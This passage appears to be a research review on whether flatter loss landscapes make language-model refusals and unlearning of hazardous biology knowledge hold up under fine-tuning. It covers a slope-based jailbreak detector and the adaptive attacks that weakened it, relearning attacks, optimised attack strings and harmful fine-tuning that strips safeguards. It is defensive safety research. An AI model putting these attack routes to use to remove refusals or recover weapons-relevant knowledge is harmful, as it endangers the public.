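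Their detector first samples ten answers and blocks the prompt if most are refusals. Otherwise, it adds a small random vector to the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens and samples ten more answers, and it does this for ten different vectors. It estimates the slope from the changes in the refusal rate and blocks the prompt if the slope is too steep. Hu and colleagues set the threshold on harmless prompts so that the detector would block at most 5% of them. They then tested the detector on six published attacks, including optimised text, rewriting by another model and translation.

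| Model and prompts | Blocked by refusal vote alone | Blocked by vote and slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, jailbreaks | 69.8% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2, harmless | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna, jailbreaks | 29.6% | 74.3% |
| Vicuna, harmless | 0.8% | 3.4% |

This result is useful, and the detector warns before the user sees an answer. It needs access to the embeddings and up to 110 sampled answers per prompt, although running them in parallel reduces the delay.

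The detector may be picking up prompts that the model sometimes refuses, rather than prompts where the slope is steep. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and moving the embeddings changes nothing. The refusal rates in two batches of ten answers will still typically differ by about 0.2. The method divides this difference by 0.02, the size of the embedding change, which gives an apparent slope of about 10. Under the same assumption, a prompt that the model never refuses has an apparent slope of exactly zero. One could check this explanation by sampling 110 answers to the unaltered prompt and counting the refusals.

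Even a perfectly measured slope would be small for a very successful jailbreak. In the toy model, the slope of the refusal probability with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and 0.01 when it refuses 1% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that attacks designed to get past the detector reduced the slope. On Vicuna, one attack that uses a second model to rewrite the request cut the share of blocked prompts from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five combinations of attack and model, the share fell by about 5 percentage points at most.

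### Comparing models before an attack

None of these studies ranks several language models by curvature and checks the ranking against how easily attackers jailbreak them. The closest check combines two studies of the same pair of models. Llama 2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna, and it also resisted jailbreaks better in tests by Hu and colleagues. But Llama 2 also refuses plain harmful requests slightly more often, so counting those refusals gives the same ranking.

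A proper test would need many models with similar refusal rates on plain requests. Researchers would measure curvature on plain and attacked requests, record their predictions, and then create new attacks for each model, using the same methods and number of attempts. Reusing old prompts would favour the models that differed most from those the prompts were written for.

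## Does training for flatness make safeguards last longer?

If sharpness makes safeguards fragile, reducing it should make them last longer. Researchers can test this by training the same safeguard with and without a method that seeks flat regions, then fine-tuning both models in the same way. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation between sharpness and fragility across finished models, but only if the method lowers sharpness and changes nothing else that affects how long the safeguard lasts. For example, the method might also change how firmly the model learns the safeguard.

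A developer might protect a model from every later user by flattening the loss on refusals before release. Leaving users to fine-tune with a flatness-seeking method only helps against accidental damage to the refusals, since someone who wants to remove them can fine-tune in the ordinary way.

### The two steps of SAM

SAM replaces the loss L at the current weights θ with the worst loss within a radius ρ:

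min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ].

Finding the worst δ exactly would take too much computation, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope within that radius. Its trial step uphill is then δ = ρg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at θ, and its update, with learning rate η, uses the gradient at the trial point:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + δ).

Within a small radius ρ of the weights θ, the worst loss is about L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian, so SAM can take curvature into account without computing H. But this is curvature along the gradient of the loss SAM minimises, and a later user's fine-tuning may move the weights in another direction.

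SAM can flatten a model, as the two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows. Gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a network that starts near (10, 0.1) stays lopsided and sharp. Near a minimum, each SAM step shrinks w₁² − w₂² by a fraction of about 2ηρ², where η is the learning rate and ρ is the perturbation radius. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the top Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, halves in about 35,000 steps.

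### Relearning dangerous knowledge

The clearest experiments are on unlearning, which means training a model to lose some knowledge and keep the rest. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) worked with the open chat model Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They minimised a forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the knowledge, plus a weighted retain loss on ordinary text. SAM's trial step raised only the forget loss.

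They then simulated an attack by training each unlearned model on a few of the texts it was meant to unlearn. The table shows accuracy on the biology test, where guessing scores 25%. NPO, GradDiff and RMU are published unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Before the attack | 20 texts | 40 texts | 60 texts | 20 texts, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
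| NPO and SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff and SAM | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU and SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

SAM slowed relearning in every case, and scores on the general knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 3 points. For NPO, though, the delay was modest. An attacker with 40 texts could raise the SAM model's accuracy to 50%, higher than the 43% reached with 20 texts on the model without SAM. SAM helped more against repetition, since three passes over 20 texts raised its accuracy to only 41%.

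SAM also helped when the new training data was unrelated to biology. Fan and colleagues trained the NPO models on 60 news articles, maths problems or film reviews, and the SAM version kept more of its unlearning each time. This is the closest they came to testing harmless fine-tuning.

Four other smoothing methods helped too. After one pass over 20 texts, accuracy was 31% with weight averaging, 35% when training averaged the forget loss over random weight changes, 38% with a penalty on curvature and 39% with a penalty on gradient size. After three passes, accuracy was 48% with the curvature penalty and 57% or 58% with the others, not far below plain NPO.

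### Flatter, or further from the edge?

As evidence of flatness, Fan and colleagues give plots rather than sharpness values. The plots show the prediction loss on the forget texts along two random directions, and they look smoother with all five methods. But random directions almost always miss the few sharp ones, so these plots can't show whether SAM flattened the directions in which relearning moves the weights.

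The radius is also tiny. Fan and colleagues set ρ, the total length of the weight change that SAM guards against, to 0.01. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the weights of a similarly sized Qwen model by 0.071 over ten steps on harmful data, and by 3.14 over one pass through Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.00001. If relearning moves Zephyr by similar distances, it leaves the region that SAM trained on almost immediately. The flattening may extend beyond that radius, but the objective doesn't require it to.

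A larger radius (ρ) can weaken relearning but also make the model worse on knowledge it was meant to keep. In a test on the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the model's verbatim recall after relearning from 58.4 to 53.0, compared with 67.5 without SAM. But its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

SAM may also work by making the model forget more thoroughly. In the toy model where one weight w sets the log-odds of refusal, the slope of the refusal loss is 0.018 at w = 4. With a radius of 1, SAM computes the slope at w = 3, which is 0.047, and applies it at w = 4, so w grows 2.6 times as fast as in ordinary training. After the same number of steps, the SAM model is more confident, has lower curvature and is further from complying. Ordinary training would reach the same point if it ran longer.

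The biology test can't rule this out for Zephyr. With NPO, both versions scored 26% before the attack, which is close to guessing, so the test can't show whether one had unlearned more than the other. The missing control is plain NPO trained until its forget loss matches the SAM version's.

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models by placing optimised strings of characters before the questions. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning, while the versions with SAM or random weight changes lost none. The SAM model's first few output tokens also differed more from the original model's, which would fit deeper forgetting. However, the paper's examples show the same attack string for the plain NPO and SAM models. If the string was optimised on only one, the other would look harder to jailbreak than it is. One of the SAM model's answers counted as successful is just the letter n repeated,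 so part of the protection may come from the model breaking down on strange input.

### Two follow-ups that point in different directions

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used a similar form of SAM to stop models from mentioning objects that aren't there when describing images. They compared their method, SARE, with an earlier unlearning method, EFUF. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

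| Model and method | Before | After relearning on 140 samples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, EFUF | 41.8% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, SARE | 34.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |

The errors rose less with SARE in all four comparisons, including those with LoRA. But SARE had also removed more errors before the attack, so the stronger unlearning might explain the slower relearning, as it might in the biology result.

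In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) found that SAM improved several unlearning methods for image classifiers and made them more resistant to relearning. But their best method, Sharp MinMax, applies SAM to only some of the network's weights. It trains those weights on the images to keep, and trains the rest to forget the other images while maximising sharpness.

Tang and Khanna scored each method on how well it forgot, how much it retained and how accurate it was on new images, relative to a network retrained without the forgotten images. On the ImageNet photographs that the network had memorised most strongly, Sharp MinMax scored 86.7%, while a standard method combined with ASAM scored 79.0%. They report that Sharp MinMax also resists relearning, which they attribute to keeping the two groups of weights apart. If resistance required a flat forget loss, this method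 should have failed. This is only one result on image classifiers, but it suggests that separating the forgotten data from everything else can produce the resistance that others attribute to flatness.

### Flattening only the weights that matter for safety

Most of a model's weights may have little to do with refusals, so flattening the loss in every direction could restrict the model for no benefit. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, try to avoid this with a method called ShaPO. They train a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, then select the 1% of neurons whose output vectors align most closely with the classifier. SAM's trial step changes only those neurons, but the update that follows changes the whole model.

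They had some reason to expect this to work. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen in this way, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety-training loss, while perturbing random sets of the same size accounted for much less.

To compare selective and uniform flattening, they trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and varied only where the trial step could move. The table shows the share of unsafe answers according to two automatic judges, MD-Judge and Nemotron. The "new" prompts come from four datasets that the model did not train on.

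| Where the trial step moves | Familiar prompts, MD-Judge | Familiar, Nemotron | New prompts, MD-Judge | New, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial step | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All weights | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Selective flattening did better than uniform flattening by 0.5 and 1.0 points on new prompts, but worse by 1.8 and 0.9 points on familiar ones. These gaps are small and could easily be due to random variation between training runs. However, perturbing a selected 1% of the neurons worked about as well as perturbing all the weights, while perturbing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

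The choice of training loss mattered far more than flattening. Without any flattening, replacing DPO with Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate unreliable training pairs, cut the share of unsafe answers to new prompts from 28.8% to 3.7%, as measured by MD-Judge.

Unlike Fan and colleagues, Yang, Tao and colleagues measured sharpness. The top Hessian eigenvalue was 25.2 for the base model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. Dr.DPO doesn't seek flatness, yet its eigenvalue was more than a third lower than DPO's, so some of the flattening may reflect a better fit to the safety data. They give no eigenvalue for uniform flattening, so it is unclear whether the selective version was any flatter. In their formula, the safe radius grows with the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, so the drop from 9.5 to 6.2 would widen it by just under a quarter if the loss stayed the same.

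The main experiments on ShaPO test it with new prompts and mislabelled training data, not later fine-tuning. ShaPO may therefore give a model better safeguards to begin with, but those experiments don't show whether the safeguards last.

### Flattening during the later fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues did study refusals, but they trained for flatness after the safety training had finished, using ASAM while fine-tuning on Alpaca. They compared this with plain fine-tuning of all the weights and with LoRA. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, and "light" and "heavy" mean 256 and about 10,000 extra refusals.

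| Model | Plain, 100 examples | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Plain, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, light | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, heavy | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, ordinary | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, light | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
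| Qwen, heavy | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, ASAM helped all six models, by 8 to 54 points. With 5,000, the benefit shrank for four of them, disappeared for the ordinary Qwen model, and stayed at about 18 points for the heavily safety-trained Llama.

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness near the model's output. They report measuring that sharpness after plain fine-tuning but not after ASAM or LoRA, so their explanation assumes that these methods lower it. ASAM flattens the loss on its training data, here Alpaca, which does not necessarily flatten the loss on refusals.

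LoRA doesn't seek flatness, yet it protected refusals better than ASAM in all 12 comparisons. A simpler explanation than flatness is that both methods change the model less than plain training does, which fits the MMLU scores. The heavily safety-trained Llama scored 63.1% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it scored 47.2% with plain training, 53.2% with ASAM and 65.3% with LoRA. The other five models show the same order, with both 100 and 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved or how well each model learned Alpaca, so a model may have kept its refusals partly by learning less.

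The training settings differed too. Plain fine-tuning used batches of 20, ASAM 10 and LoRA 32, and LoRA's learning rate was four times as high. With 100 examples and five passes, ASAM took 50 steps and plain fine-tuning 25. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, smaller batches generally damaged refusals more, so batch size probably doesn't explain ASAM's advantage. But a comparison with plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might help explain it. Guo and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Kim and colleagues attribute much of the safety loss to aggressive training settings.

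None of this protects a released model from an attacker, who can choose the fine-tuning method. LoRA does not protect against harmful data. When Springer and colleagues used it to fine-tune two small models on openly harmful examples, both became very harmful.

For a developer, the useful experiment would use SAM when training the model to refuse, but not in later fine-tuning. The closest example is Guo and colleagues' heavily safety-trained Llama. The loss landscape around its refusals became much flatter without SAM, yet the model lost most of those refusals after plain fine-tuning on 100 examples.

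### Flatness from pre-training onwards

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin before safety training. Their method, GO, adds random noise to the weights before each forward pass, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original ones. It therefore minimises the average loss nearby, whereas SAM minimises the worst, and it needs only one gradient per step.

A version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights was pre-trained on web text with either GO or the standard optimiser AdamW, then fine-tuned on Alpaca with an ordinary optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the GO model had a slightly higher loss on web text than the AdamW model, at 2.97 against 2.94. After fine-tuning, its loss on web text was lower, at 3.37 against 3.49, and it had learned Alpaca almost as fast. This tests forgetting in general, because a model like this has no refusal behaviour to forget.

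In a shorter set of runs, they compared GO with SAM and with continuous dropout, which adds noise to the activations. They measured the loss on the original web text after adding random noise to the weights, and again after fine-tuning had moved the weights a fixed distance. Fixing the distance rules out smaller updates as the explanation for any difference between the methods. The table shows the results for the largest noise and the largest distance they tested.

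| Pre-training method | Random noise | Fine-tuned on C4 (web text) | Fine-tuned on maths | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Dropout, noise 0.1 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Dropout, noise 0.4 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

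(The table leaves out Alpaca because the published figures for AdamW there nearly repeat its noise figures, which may be a copying error.)

The model trained with GO forgot the least on all three datasets, so training for robustness to noise did help. But models that resisted noise better did not always forget less, contrary to the "strict correspondence" that Chen and colleagues claim. Light dropout made the model much more resistant to noise than AdamW did, yet that model forgot the most on every dataset. The model trained with SAM at the smaller radius was also flatter under noise than the AdamW model, but forgot slightly more.

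They also argue that random noise should do at least as much damage as harmless fine-tuning. But the AdamW model lost more from fine-tuning on any of these three datasets than from noise about a hundred times as long. In the units they give, the largest noise had a total length of about 394, and the largest fine-tuning distance was about 4.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* also argues for flattening at this early stage. It is unknown whether the benefit carries over to refusals in a large chat model.

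Longer pre-training might have a similar effect without a special optimiser. Chen and colleagues found that the basin widens during pre-training, and suggest that training past the point where the loss stops improving could make a model more robust to later fine-tuning. Their evidence is the basin's width under random noise, but the dropout results show that this width doesn't reliably predict forgetting. Kalra and colleagues measured curvature along the next training step and saw it rise through most of OLMo-2 7B's pre-training. Both findings can be true, since a model can become flatter in most directions and sharper in the few that training uses. In that case, longer pre-training could make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning even as its basin widens.
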